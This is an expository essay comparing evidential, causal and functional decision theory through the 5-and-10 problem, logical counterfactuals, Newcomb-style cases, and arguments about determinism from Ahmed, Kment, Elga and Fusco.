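The belief that keeps the agent on the left has to be strong, though not absolute. If 2% of healthy agents went right, damaged agents would make up only about 2.4% of those on the right-hand road. Going right would then be worth about 7.6, and the agent would switch. If only 0.5% of healthy agents went right, going right would be worth about 0.9, and the agent would stay on the left. The break-even point is just under 1%.

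These figures assume that the agent knows the conditional probabilities exactly. If the agent has to estimate them, its estimates will be less accurate when they are conditional on improbable events. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns that they may be nonsensical for an action the agent almost certainly won't take.

### Are conditional probabilities the wrong counterfactuals?

Even when the probabilities conditional on an action exist, they carry information about what would in fact lead the agent to take that action. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that this, rather than division by zero, is the main problem. In the worked example, damage would lead the agent to go right. But the agent needs to know how things would go if it went right, and the damage is irrelevant to that.

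Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar diagnosis. When an EDT agent imagines an action, she keeps every correlation between that action and the world, even those that no mechanism would maintain if she acted differently. In their example, a CDT agent hears that, statistically, he takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has hit him. He takes the $100 anyway and so makes the warning false, whereas an EDT agent makes it true by heeding it. They think CDT errs too, in the opposite direction, by dropping correlations that matter, such as the one between an agent's choice and a reliable prediction of it.

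The worked case supports their criticism but also shows its limits. In the right-hand column of the table, the agent follows the same rule, takes account of the same kind of correlation and takes the better road. Conditioning fails to correct an agent that already expects to go left, but it doesn't make a healthy agent go that way. An evidentialist could therefore blame the starting belief, but would then have to explain how an agent should choose among self-confirming beliefs.

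### Can an evidentialist ignore actions that never happen?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argues in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* that EDT doesn't need a separate notion of causation. On his account, EDT agrees with CDT if the agent's beliefs have the statistical independences that the causal diagram implies, and if the agent conditions on all the inputs to its decision as well as on the decision itself. An agent that already knows these inputs learns nothing more about them from its choice, so conditioning on the choice gives the same result as intervening on it.

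A commenter objected that this holds only for actions that have a positive probability given those inputs. Unlike EDT, CDT can assess an action that never happens. Another commenter asked why that should matter, since probability theory routinely disregards null events (those with probability zero) and this isn't considered a flaw. The answer in the thread was that the agent needs an action's expected utility to justify not taking it, and must condition on the action to find that utility.

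That answer seems right. Someone averaging over what will happen can safely disregard null events, because they contribute nothing to the average. But in the worked case without cosmic rays, an agent that always goes left gets 5 every time and disregards the event that would have given it 10, even though that event is null only because of how the agent chooses.

### Does it help to add noise and shrink it to zero?

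The same defender of EDT then suggested adding a little random noise to the agent's actions and letting the noise go to zero, much as one avoids dividing by zero when differentiating a function. This works in the plain 5-and-10 problem. If the agent has any chance of taking the $10 by a harmless slip, the expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is exactly $10. This stays true as the chance of a slip shrinks, so the limit is also $10.

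Jessica Taylor developed this idea into a theorem in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. She noticed that the belief "I always take the $5" is unstable, because the slightest doubt about it corrects the agent's estimate for the $10. Her agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including ones about the agent itself. An oracle is noisy if every possible set of answers has some chance of occurring. With a noisy oracle, every action also has some chance, so all the conditional probabilities are well defined. Taylor allows only oracles that are limits of noisy ones and that answer accurately about themselves. She proves that with any such oracle, the agent takes the $10. She compares the method to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which requires a player's strategy to make sense even if the other players occasionally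 slip.

The commenter who proposed shrinking the noise granted that there would be a serious obstacle if the answer depended on how one did it, but thought this unlikely. In the worked case, it does depend on that. Let ε be the probability of damage, and let δ be the probability that a healthy agent heading left goes right by a harmless slip. Then

P(damaged | right) = (ε/2) / (ε/2 + (1 − ε)δ).

If δ shrinks to zero while ε stays at 0.001, this probability rises to 1 and going right is worth −90. If ε shrinks to zero while δ stays fixed, the probability falls to 0 and going right is worth 10. If both shrink to zero, going right can be worth any amount in between, depending on how fast each shrinks. If cosmic rays are the only source of noise, δ is zero and going right is worth −90 however rare the rays become.

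Noise therefore solves the problem only if it is harmless and common enough. With ε at 0.001, healthy agents would have to slip almost 1% of the time, more than nine times the rate of damage. The obvious reason for an evidentialist to insist on harmless slips is that going right doesn't cause damage, but that is a causal judgement, which EDT was supposed to do without. Taylor's condition doesn't remove the problem either. The slips it introduces vanish in the limit while the cosmic rays remain, so an agent that always goes left still satisfies it.

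Taylor later found a similar failure without cosmic rays when she split a choice among three actions between two agents. The first agent either takes a payoff of 0 or passes control to the second, who chooses between 1/2 and 1. In one equilibrium, the first always passes control and the second always takes 1/2. In the noisy versions that approach this equilibrium, the first agent is more likely to take the 0 when the second takes the 1, so the second avoids the 1. Taylor describes this as an irrational threat that affects the outcome even though its probability is zero. As with the damaged circuits, the failure depends on what the noise is correlated with.

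### Does self-knowledge remove the bad correlation?

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the tickle defence in the 1980s. According to this defence, an agent in the earlier smoking gene example who has noticed her desire to smoke learns nothing more about her health from smoking, so EDT permits her to smoke. Philosophers usually call the example the smoking lesion problem and use a lesion instead of a gene. Eells also objected that the problem is contrived, because it requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires.

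Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and they think the problem is even more unfair to EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not correlate with the lesion. For the agent's statistics to be accurate, she must live among people who make decisions differently from her, and she must not know it. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

The cosmic-ray problem is a better test of EDT than the smoking case, where the correlation disappears if all the agents act on it. In the cosmic-ray problem, the correlation between going right and being damaged persists *because* healthy agents act on it.

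Suppose the agent at the fork can examine its own circuits before choosing, and finds that it is healthy. The probability of damage is now zero on both roads, so the loss of 100 drops out of the calculation. If healthy agents occasionally go right by a harmless slip, however rarely, going right is worth 10 and going left is worth 5, so the agent goes right. Self-knowledge and harmless noise together solve the worked case, though neither is enough alone. If only damaged agents ever go right, then once the examination rules out damage, the probability of going right is zero, and the agent again divides by zero when it conditions on that action.

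In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the ray reverses what the agent would otherwise have done, so it could also strike after she has finished examining herself. Introspection then couldn't rule it out, and taking the $100 would still be a sign that it had struck. She could condition on her decision instead of her movement, since the decision comes before the ray. But if she always decides on the $1, deciding on the $100 has probability zero.

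Soares and Fallenstein also give a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help at all. An investing agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends a message asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. She explains all this in the message. Once it arrives, paying implies that there is no scandal and refusing implies that there is one, so an agent using EDT compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and pays.

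Paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The two are correlated because of the researcher's rule for sending the message, so the correlation remains even if the agent knows its own motives perfectly. An agent that would pay loses about $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. An EDT agent that could commit before any message arrived would compare those averages and commit to refusing.

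## Does causal decision theory solve the 5-and-10 problem?

At first sight, causal decision theory seems to solve the problem. The agents that went wrong asked what they could prove, or what was probable, given that they took the $10. A causal decision theorist thinks they should have asked what taking the $10 would cause. In the causal graph for the problem, the agent's program determines its action, and its action determines its payoff. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent cuts the arrow from program to action, sets the action to taking the $10, and follows the remaining arrow to a payoff of 10. The same steps give a payoff of 5 for taking the $5.

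Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, sets out Pearl's rule for this calculation. The probability of everything in the graph is a product with one factor for each node, and each factor gives the probability of that node given its immediate causes. Here,

P(program, action, payoff) = P(program) × P(action | program) × P(payoff | action).

An intervention deletes the factor for the node that the agent sets. Setting the action to $10 leaves

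P(program) × P(payoff | action = $10).

The deleted factor contained everything the program implies about the agent's choice, so an agent that is certain it will take the $5 still assigns taking the $10 a value of 10. The agent also avoids dividing by zero, because a causal model includes the last factor from the start, and that factor describes how the payoff depends on the action even if the action never happens.

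The spurious proof also fails. It depended on the agent taking the $5 if PA proves that the $5 is better. An agent that compares causal expectations takes the $10 whatever PA proves about it. It then gets $10, so the sentence the proof depended on, that taking the $10 yields nothing, is false. A belief that it will take the $5 no longer confirms itself, because the agent takes the $10 anyway and learns that the belief was wrong.

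A CDT agent also takes the right-hand road at the fork and refuses to pay the honest researcher, and it doesn't need random slips to do either.

### Where does the graph come from?

All this assumes that the agent has the right causal graph. Yudkowsky complains that academic discussions of CDT often treat the probabilities under an intervention as "heaven-sent". This is harmless in many settings, because Pearl also explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. But an agent in the 5-and-10 problem starts with two program texts, one of which runs the other, and no causal graph to intervene on.

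Demski and Garrabrant point out that the order in which people present the problem hides this. People first describe the bills and then supply an agent, and if that agent does badly, they try another. They can swap agents only because they have already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with a hole where the agent goes. Demski and Garrabrant consider that division most of the work of solving the problem. The problem then looks easy to someone outside it, who can put in an agent that takes the $10 and see that it gets $10, but the agent inside the problem can't do this.

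The forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly distinguishes external problems, which ask what decision maximises utility, from reflective ones, which ask what decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser. The external version of the 5-and-10 problem is trivial, but the reflective version is open to arguments like one in the wiki entry *5-and-10*. An agent that knows it always goes for the most money reasons that if it chose the $5, then $5 would have to be more than $10, and so it should choose the $5. An intervention blocks this argument, because an action set by intervention is no evidence of what the agent prefers. But the agent has to know that the intervention should cut the link between its preferences and its action.

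A proposal posted on LessWrong in 2021 writes the hole into the program text. The universe becomes a function that takes an agent as its input:

```
U(agent):
    if the agent returns 10, return 10
    if the agent returns 5, return 5
```

The agent A can also build two copies of itself, altered only so that one returns 5 in this decision and the other returns 10. A then looks for proofs about what U returns when it runs each copy. These proofs are short because each copy returns a fixed number, and they show that the first gets 5 and the second gets 10. The problem from Löb's theorem does not arise, because "U run with a program that returns 10 yields 10" is true whatever A itself does. Swapping the default action, which changed the original program's choice, has no effect here.

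A commenter agreed that this works but objected that it is basically CDT, with the altered program serving as do(). The commenter also doubted that the method would handle the other problems people had designed proof-searching agents to solve. The proposer replied that he only wanted to get very simple decisions right, and that the method seemed compatible with any decision theory.

That reply is a large concession. A programmer can also write Newcomb's problem as a function of an agent, with a predictor that runs the agent's program. If the function also gives the altered program to the predictor, a program altered to take one box gets $1,000,000 and one altered to take both gets $1,000, so A takes one box. If the predictor instead keeps its own copy of the original A, the alteration doesn't affect the prediction, and A takes both boxes because that gets $1,000 more. The two versions describe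 the same events, but the agent's choice depends on which one the programmer wrote.

The proposer also acknowledged a drawback when programs can read each other's code. Some programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if their cooperation makes the other player cooperate. Neither an altered program that always cooperates nor one that always defects meets that condition, so A expects such an opponent to defect either way, and it defects too.

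### What if the program returned something else?

Altering the program avoids the harder question of what would happen if the agent itself took the $10. A different program could return 10, but the agent's own program returns 5. Given that program's text, "A returns 10" is mathematically false. A supposition that contradicts logic or mathematics is called a *counterlogical*.

Ordinary counterfactuals don't require supposing a logical contradiction. If the agent is a robot, one can suppose that its arm reaches for the $10 although its program returned 5, perhaps because a motor jams. This is logically consistent, though if the laws of nature are deterministic, it conflicts with the past or the laws. In the two-program version of the 5-and-10 problem, the action is the program's output, so setting the action to $10 means supposing that a program that returns 5 returns 10, which is a contradiction.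 Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't be used here for that reason.

The orthodox account of counterfactuals in philosophy would bring back the original problem of vacuous truth, with "would" in place of the plain "if". It counts every counterfactual with an impossible first half as true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, considers two claims: if whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is, and if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is. Whales presumably couldn't have been fish, so the orthodox account makes both claims true, even though they seem incompatible. Likewise, if an agent's program returns 5 and couldn't have returned 10, then it's true that the agent *would* get $10 if the program returned 10, and also true that it *would* get nothing.

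Pearl's method cuts the arrow into the output node, which stops the agent from running its program, getting 5, and deriving a contradiction. But someone still has to decide which other facts change with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares use 6288 + 1048 = 7336 as their standard example of a fixed mathematical fact. If that sum were 3159 instead, then 6289 + 1048 might be 3160, if adding one still raises a sum by one, or 7337, if the rest of arithmetic stays as it is. The rules of arithmetic can't determine which, because the supposition already violates them.

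Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They say mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. They also say an agent needs only a small part of a theory of such reasoning, enough to work out how a prediction of its action would change if its decision procedure had a different output. The second point is reasonable, but the first helps less with the 5-and-10 problem. Mathematicians are comfortable because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, while an agent that has deduced its own output has already proved what it will do.

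### Should the agent intervene on its act or on its output?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend *functional decision theory* (FDT), under which an agent should treat its choice as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. CDT intervenes on the physical act, while FDT intervenes on the function's output and lets everything that depends on that output change with it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need counterlogicals to describe what would happen if the function had a different output.

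In Newcomb's problem, the two interventions lead to opposite choices. The physical act doesn't affect the prediction, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. In the FDT agent's graph, arrows run from the function's output to both the act and the prediction, because the predictor worked out what that function would return. Setting the output to "take one box" therefore raises the probability of a full box to 0.99, and setting it to "take both" lowers it to 0.01. E[U | do(output = one box)] is then $990,000 and E[U | do(output = both boxes)] is $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

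EDT gives the same numbers, but the FDT agent reaches them differently and doesn't always agree with EDT. In the smoking example, whether someone has the gene doesn't depend on what the function returns, so the FDT agent's graph has no arrow from the output to the cancer, and the agent smokes, as a CDT agent would.

Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT makes the agent imagine impossible things. Suppose a CDT agent has faced a perfect predictor and is walking away with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had it taken only the opaque box, the agent says it would have left with nothing. But then the perfect predictor would have been wrong. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent's answer is correct because the box was already empty, and that taking both boxes was better with the contents held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept this as independent support for CDT, since holding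 the contents fixed is just CDT's way of imagining the alternative. If the agent instead holds fixed the link between its decision function and the prediction, taking one box is better. Their objection seems right, but it counts equally against FDT's claim to have found the natural comparison.

CDT and FDT agents both take the $10 in the plain 5-and-10 problem. Their choices can differ if the money comes from a machine that ignores which bill the agent takes and pays whatever amount a second computer, running the same program, returns. Intervening on the act doesn't affect the payoff, so a CDT agent is indifferent between the bills. Intervening on the program's output changes what both computers return, so an FDT agent chooses the $10 and gets it. A software agent could easily be in a situation like this, where it isn't obvious which run of the program counts as its act.

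Nobody has a general way to construct the graph that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and describes the world as it would be if that sentence were true, but they couldn't define one. They instead require the graph as an input, and say that how to infer it is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also defends FDT, says that a full specification would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar.

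They also considered an agent that asks what would happen if it used a *different* decision function, much as the 2021 proposal does. This agent still needs the counterlogical it was trying to avoid. Every substitute function is possible, which seems to remove the contradiction, but the predictor studied the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the action, the agent has to imagine the predictor treating the actual function as if it behaved like the substitute.

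### Can an agent do without logical counterfactuals?

Jessica Taylor thinks the search for a theory of logical counterfactuals is a mistake. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she describes a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. If the robot could have taken action Y instead, there is a possible world where A returns Y even though A returns X, and that world is incoherent. Taylor argues that there can be no good account of such worlds, because any thorough reasoning about them ends in contradiction.

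Her first alternative is *counterfactual nonrealism*, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While the agent is still unsure what it will do, it can use material conditionals of the form "if I take Y, I get at least this much". Once it knows its choice, the conditionals about its other options are vacuous. The proof-searching agents already work this way, so nonrealism doesn't protect them from spurious proofs, and Taylor thinks they probably need something like the chicken rule. Nonrealism also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. An observer with more computing power may already know what the other agent will do, which makes every conditional about that agent's alternatives vacuous for the observer.

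The second alternative, which Taylor had come to prefer, is *policy-dependent source code*. A policy assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. One program can't implement two different policies, so if the robot had taken Y on seeing its code, its code would have been some other program B instead of A, and the robot would have seen B.

This handles the 5-and-10 problem. An agent proves that it will take the $5 by showing that its code is A and that A returns 5. When it considers taking the $10, it supposes that its code is something other than A, so the proof no longer applies and the supposition is coherent. However, the agent's choice now has implications for the past. If its code had been B, the programmers would have written B, and something earlier would have led them to do so. Taylor accepts this, but it conflicts with CDT, which holds the past fixed.

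In the discussion under the post, Demski doubted that such an agent would choose well. Suppose it faces a long series of choices in which going left always pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that would go right after all that experience. The worlds that produce such programs may be very unlike the real one, and in some of them going right might pay 100.

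Demski made this more precise with a family of programs that contain an exception. The Nth program goes right if at least N rounds have passed and it has gone right in at most 1/N of them. If about 10% of the worlds that contain such programs are far better than the real one, the agent should find a program in one of these better worlds by around N = 10. Whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, going right would be a sign that it is that program, so it goes right. On this argument, it never learns to go left consistently. Demski acknowledged that he was arguing loosely and that the outcome was far from obvious.

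Taylor replied that the logical-counterfactual account is stranger, because it implies that if a program that maximises money goes right, going right must somehow maximise money. It is easier, she argued, to believe that the program isn't a maximiser. She compared Demski's case to the smoking lesion and expected her approach to have a lot in common with EDT. That comparison makes Demski's worry more pressing. The agent at the fork stayed on the left because only damaged agents went right, and an agent using Taylor's approach also evaluates an action by what sort of agent would take it.

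Another commenter suggested that the alternative program be exactly like A except for returning Y in this one decision, as in the 2021 proposal. This would rule out Demski's wonderful worlds if the rest of the world stayed the same. Taylor agreed that her theory doesn't fully determine the alternative program, but thought that this often doesn't matter. When it does matter, the agent must again judge what to hold fixed.

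### Permissive CDT

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes *permissive CDT*, a position he sets out in order to reject. He uses "CDT" broadly, for any theory that relies on counterfactuals, whether causal or logical. On the permissive view, a theory of counterfactuals should perhaps impose a few rules of coherence and leave the rest to the agent, rather than provide a method for working counterfactuals out. The idea comes from probability theory, where the axioms rule out incoherent beliefs but don't determine what anyone should believe about tomorrow's weather.

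Permissive CDT takes as basic a conditional C(A | B), read as "if B were the case, A would be". Nothing defines it in terms of proofs, probabilities or graphs. The agent takes whichever action looks best according to these conditionals, with no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The one axiom that Demski specifies is

C(A | B) and B together imply A.

If the agent believes that taking the $10 would bring nothing, but it takes the $10 and gets $10, its belief was false. Demski allows further axioms, as long as they are weak enough to let an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

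This blocks spurious proofs earlier than Taylor's proposals do. An agent may prove "I take the $10 → I get nothing" and still believe that taking the $10 would get it $10, because the axiom doesn't require it to turn a proved material conditional into a counterfactual. An agent that starts with the correct counterfactuals therefore takes the $10, whatever it proves about its own behaviour.

The same freedom protects an agent that starts with the wrong ones. Suppose that it believes

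C(payoff is 5 | take the $5) and C(payoff is 0 | take the $10).

The agent takes the $5 and gets 5, so its first belief passes the test. Its second belief, that the $10 would bring nothing, is false by any ordinary standard. But the axiom rules that belief out only if the agent takes the $10, and the agent takes the $5 because it holds that belief. Since the axiom doesn't require the agent to try the $10 even once, the agent can face the same choice every day and keep the false belief forever.

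A causal decision theorist might blame the agent's bad beliefs rather than any decision theory, since someone who wrongly thinks a bill is forged will also leave it on the table. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* defends CDT in a related way, arguing that some of the problems raised about agents who foresee the consequences of their choices are really problems for our theories of what to suppose when we suppose a different choice. Even someone satisfied with CDT may find this kind of defence incomplete. The blog post *Why would you do that?* expresses certainty that taking both boxes is right and finds the alleged counterexamples to CDT unpersuasive, but still raises a worry about how exactly to state the theory.

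The comparison with a forged bill is imperfect because someone who suspects a forgery is wrong about the actual bill and can check by inspecting it. The agent in the 5-and-10 problem may be right about every actual fact and still believe that taking the $10 would bring nothing. It may even have read the line of U that pays out 10 if A returns 10, but the axiom doesn't connect the text of U to any counterfactual. Pearl's rule connects them, but only for an agent that already has the right graph.

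## What if the past and the laws already fix what the agent will do?

A similar difficulty arises for people if determinism is true, meaning that the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws of nature, settles everything that happens later. A woman who lowers her hand could then have raised it only if the past or the laws had been different. Under CDT, she should hold fixed whatever she doesn't influence, which includes both the past and the laws. But as Schwarz (2014) points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, the past and the laws together entail what she does, so she can't hold both fixed and still suppose that she acts differently.

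Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, turned this into an argument against CDT using two bets, which he discusses in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

### A bet on the past

An earlier draft, Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, describes the first bet. Suzie is certain that determinism is true. Billy offers her two bets on a proposition P, and she picks one by raising or lowering her hand. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

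| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Suzie lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie has no influence over what the world was like in 10 million BC, so a CDT agent in her place gives P the same probability p whichever act she considers. The causal expectations in dollars are

raise: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
lower: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

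Raising her hand is better by $9 for every value of p. But she knows before she chooses that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. These amounts are the evidential expectations of the two acts, so an EDT agent lowers her hand and wins $1.

The calculation relies on David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, which says that if Suzie had done otherwise, the world would have been exactly the same until shortly before her act. A tiny violation of the actual laws, such as one extra neuron firing, would then have led to the other act. P concerns only the ancient state of the world and what the *actual* laws imply about it, so supposing a different act doesn't change whether P is true.

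Ahmed shows why this is odd by sorting the outcomes differently. If Suzie raises her hand, she wins $10 only in an imagined world where the laws fail just before she acts. Raising it therefore amounts to betting at ten to one that the laws will fail, though she is certain they won't.

A causal decision theorist might say that this is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where CDT also recommends the dominant option and the agent ends up poorer. Ahmed replies that people disagree about Newcomb's problem, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, wanted her to lower her hand. This included causal decision theorists, who insisted that CDT must somehow recommend this too. He adds that perfect predictors are science fiction, while many sensible people believe in determinism.

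Another defence is to ignore the $10 win and the $10 loss, since determinism rules them out. Lowering then wins $1 and raising loses $1, so lowering is clearly better. Ahmed replies that CDT as it stands doesn't allow this, because when Suzie supposes that she raises her hand, she must still use the probability she gave P before choosing.

Giving up determinism doesn't help much either. In another version, the laws only make it 80% likely that Suzie's act matches the past, where lowering her hand matches a past state Q and raising it matches the absence of Q. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q obtained and loses $1 if not, while lowering it wins $1 if Q obtained and loses $3 if not. A CDT agent again raises her hand, because doing so is $2 better whether or not Q obtained. But Q is only 20% likely given that she raises it, so she loses an average of 20 cents, whereas she would have gained an average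 of 20 cents by lowering it.

### A bet on the laws

In the second, simpler bet, an agent is 90% confident that L, a deterministic theory, correctly describes the laws of nature. The agent must affirm or deny L and cares only about being right, which is worth 1, while being wrong is worth 0. It seems obvious that the agent should affirm L. *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* (Kment 2023) shows why CDT, combined with Lewis's counterfactuals, never rates affirming L above denying it.

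Suppose that L is true and the agent will affirm it. If the agent had denied L instead, the past would have been the same but a law would have failed. L would then have been false, so the denial would have been correct. Now suppose that L is true and the agent will deny it. If the agent had affirmed L, L would again have been false, so the affirmation would have been wrong.

| | Affirming L would pay | Denying L would pay |
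|---|---|---|
| L is true and the agent will affirm it | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and the agent will deny it | 0 | 0 |
| L is false, and would be false either way | 0 | 1 |

Affirming L is no better than denying it in any row. If the agent is equally likely to affirm or deny L, the rows have probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The causal expected value is then 0.45 for affirming and 0.55 for denying, so a CDT agent denies a theory it is 90% sure of. For an EDT agent whose choice is no evidence about L, the expected value is 0.9 for affirming and 0.1 for denying.

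A natural response is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. On this view, if Suzie had raised her hand, the distant past would have been slightly different and P would have been false. Cian Dorr defended such an account of counterfactuals in 2016, and Schwarz's later post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that it makes CDT give the answers Ahmed wants in both bets.

Kment answers this with a bet that reverses the roles of the past and the laws. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, together with *yesterday's actual state of the world*, determine that Suzie lowers her hand. When she considers acting differently, she now lets the past vary and holds the laws fixed. The proposition is about the actual past, so its truth still doesn't depend on what she does. The table is the same as before, and a CDT agent raises her hand and loses $1. A bet like this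 can therefore be written against a CDT agent whether she lets the past or the laws vary.

### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2022) shows that the trouble isn't specific to any one account of counterfactuals. He proves that three claims can't all be true.

The first, which he calls Bet, is that an agent that cares only about being right should affirm a deterministic theory D if it thinks D is more likely true than false. In Elga's version, the agent affirms D by raising its hand and denies D by leaving its hand down.

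The second, Two-box, is about a version of Newcomb's problem without a predictor. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent now raises its hand. H being true is worth M to the agent, and leaving its hand down is worth T, which is much less. The agent can't influence the state of the world in 1900, and leaving its hand down is better by T whether or not H is true. Two-box is the claim that the agent should leave its hand down, for the same reason that causal decision theorists take both boxes.

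The third claim, Suppositional, is that some suppositional theory gives both answers. On such a theory, the agent values each act by supposing that it performs the act, adjusting its probabilities accordingly, and using them to average the utilities. EDT adjusts the probabilities by conditioning on the act, and the usual versions of CDT adjust them using counterfactuals or Lewis's hypotheses about causal dependence. Elga requires only that the adjusted values obey the probability axioms and make the supposed act certain.

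His short proof involves two acts, called "up" and "down" here. P_up and P_down are the probabilities the agent uses when it supposes each act.

1. If D is true and the hand goes up, then the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entailed that it would, so H is true. Hence P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H).
2. Two-box requires P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H). Otherwise, raising the hand would count in favour of H, and a large enough M would outweigh T.
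3. If H is true and the hand stays down, then D is false. Hence P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not-D).
4. Together, these give P_up(D) ≤ P_down(not-D).
5. Bet requires the opposite. The agent affirms D by raising its hand, so affirming is better only if P_up(D) > P_down(not-D).

EDT conflicts with Two-box, and defenders of EDT are happy to give that claim up. Causal decision theorists find all three claims attractive, and Elga, who is one, doesn't choose between them. He mentions one non-suppositional theory that gives both answers, Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, but notes that it faces a proposed counterexample.

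Another response, from the philosopher James Joyce, is that an agent isn't really facing a decision if the laws and the past determine its act, so it should evaluate its options on the assumption that they don't. Kment objects with an example in which an agent that is nearly certain of determinism can bet on it or against it. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. On Joyce's reasoning, the agent should ignore the case in which determinism is true and bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1.

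### Can the agent's beliefs shift while it decides?

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) challenges the assumption that an agent evaluates its acts with the same probabilities in both of Elga's problems. An agent that starts to lean towards an act becomes more confident that it will perform that act, and so more confident of whatever the act is evidence for.

Fusco illustrates this with an agent who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that he would go. The agent starts 75% sure that he will stay and that she predicted it. The causal expectation is 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 for staying and 0.25 × $15 = $3.75 for going. As he leans towards staying, he becomes surer that the money is in Hoboken, which makes staying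 look even better.

Now suppose that, instead of this offer, a predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she predicted that he would stay, and he can collect a further $5 in Secaucus if he goes. This is a Newcomb problem, so a CDT agent goes to Secaucus, becoming surer on the way that the $20 isn't in his account. He started with the same beliefs as under the previous offer, but he chooses differently, and by the time he acts his beliefs differ too.

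In Fusco's reply to Elga, the laws of nature take the place of the predictor. An agent who is offered the bet on D leans towards raising its hand and becomes confident that the laws predicted this. In the Newcomb case, it leans the other way. So an agent could start from one set of probabilities and make both choices, even though no single set supports both. If the agent faces the two problems at once, the payoffs add up. Leaving its hand down then dominates only if T is worth more than winning the bet on D, so CDT needn't recommend leaving it down.

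The comparison with a predictor leaves out an important difference. Even an excellent predictor could have been wrong, so we can suppose that it expected the agent to stay and that the agent went to Secaucus. But we can't consistently suppose that D is true, that the past and D together entail a raised hand, and that the hand stays down. Elga also proves, drawing on Solomon's *Causal decision theory’s predetermination problem* (2019), that if an agent is more than 50% confident in D, no way of supposing an act can leave the probabilities of both D and H unchanged. Leaning towards an act changes the agent's confidence in H but not in D, so this result still applies when the agent finishes deliberating.

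The earlier bet on L shows the difficulty. Suppose the agent has become certain that it will affirm L, and it always holds the past fixed. Affirming is now worth 0.9, but denying is worth 1, since L would have been false if the agent had denied it. If it always holds the laws fixed instead, it affirms L but raises its hand in the Newcomb case, contrary to Two-box. Fusco deliberately assumes very little about how supposing an act works, and argues that the advice in a deterministic version of the New Jersey case doesn't depend on the details, but the advice in the bet on L does seem to depend on them.

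### Kment's combination of the two theories

Kment gives up Two-box in some cases and keeps it in others. He thinks an agent should hold fixed all the *unaffected facts*, which are the facts that the agent's decision doesn't causally influence, including the past and the laws. On his view, the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with these facts.

If Suzie's raising her hand is compatible with the actual past and laws, P is false and she loses $1. If her lowering it is compatible with them, P is true and she wins $1. So she lowers her hand. Ordinary CDT didn't allow this crossing-out, but Kment's assumption of compatibility gives a reason for it.

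In general, Kment's rule gives an act a the value

U(a) = w × (evidential expectation, if the unaffected facts settle whether a happens) + (1 − w) × (causal expectation, if they don't),

where w is the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether a happens, given that they are compatible with a. An agent certain of determinism therefore follows EDT, and one certain that nothing settles its act follows CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the first takes one box and the second takes both.

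This can make the values of the acts jump suddenly. Suppose an agent gives the opaque box a 50% chance of holding the million and is 99% sure that the prediction is right. If it thinks the past gives one of its acts a chance of 99.99%, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If it is certain that the past settles the act, the values are EDT's usual $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant conditional probabilities jump too, so we should expect the values to do the same. That explains the jump, but someone who doubts that the last 0.01% should make such a large difference also has a reason to doubt the rule. Ahmed's version with the 80% match is also a problem again, because an agent certain that the past doesn't settle its act follows CDT and takes the bet that loses 20 cents on average.

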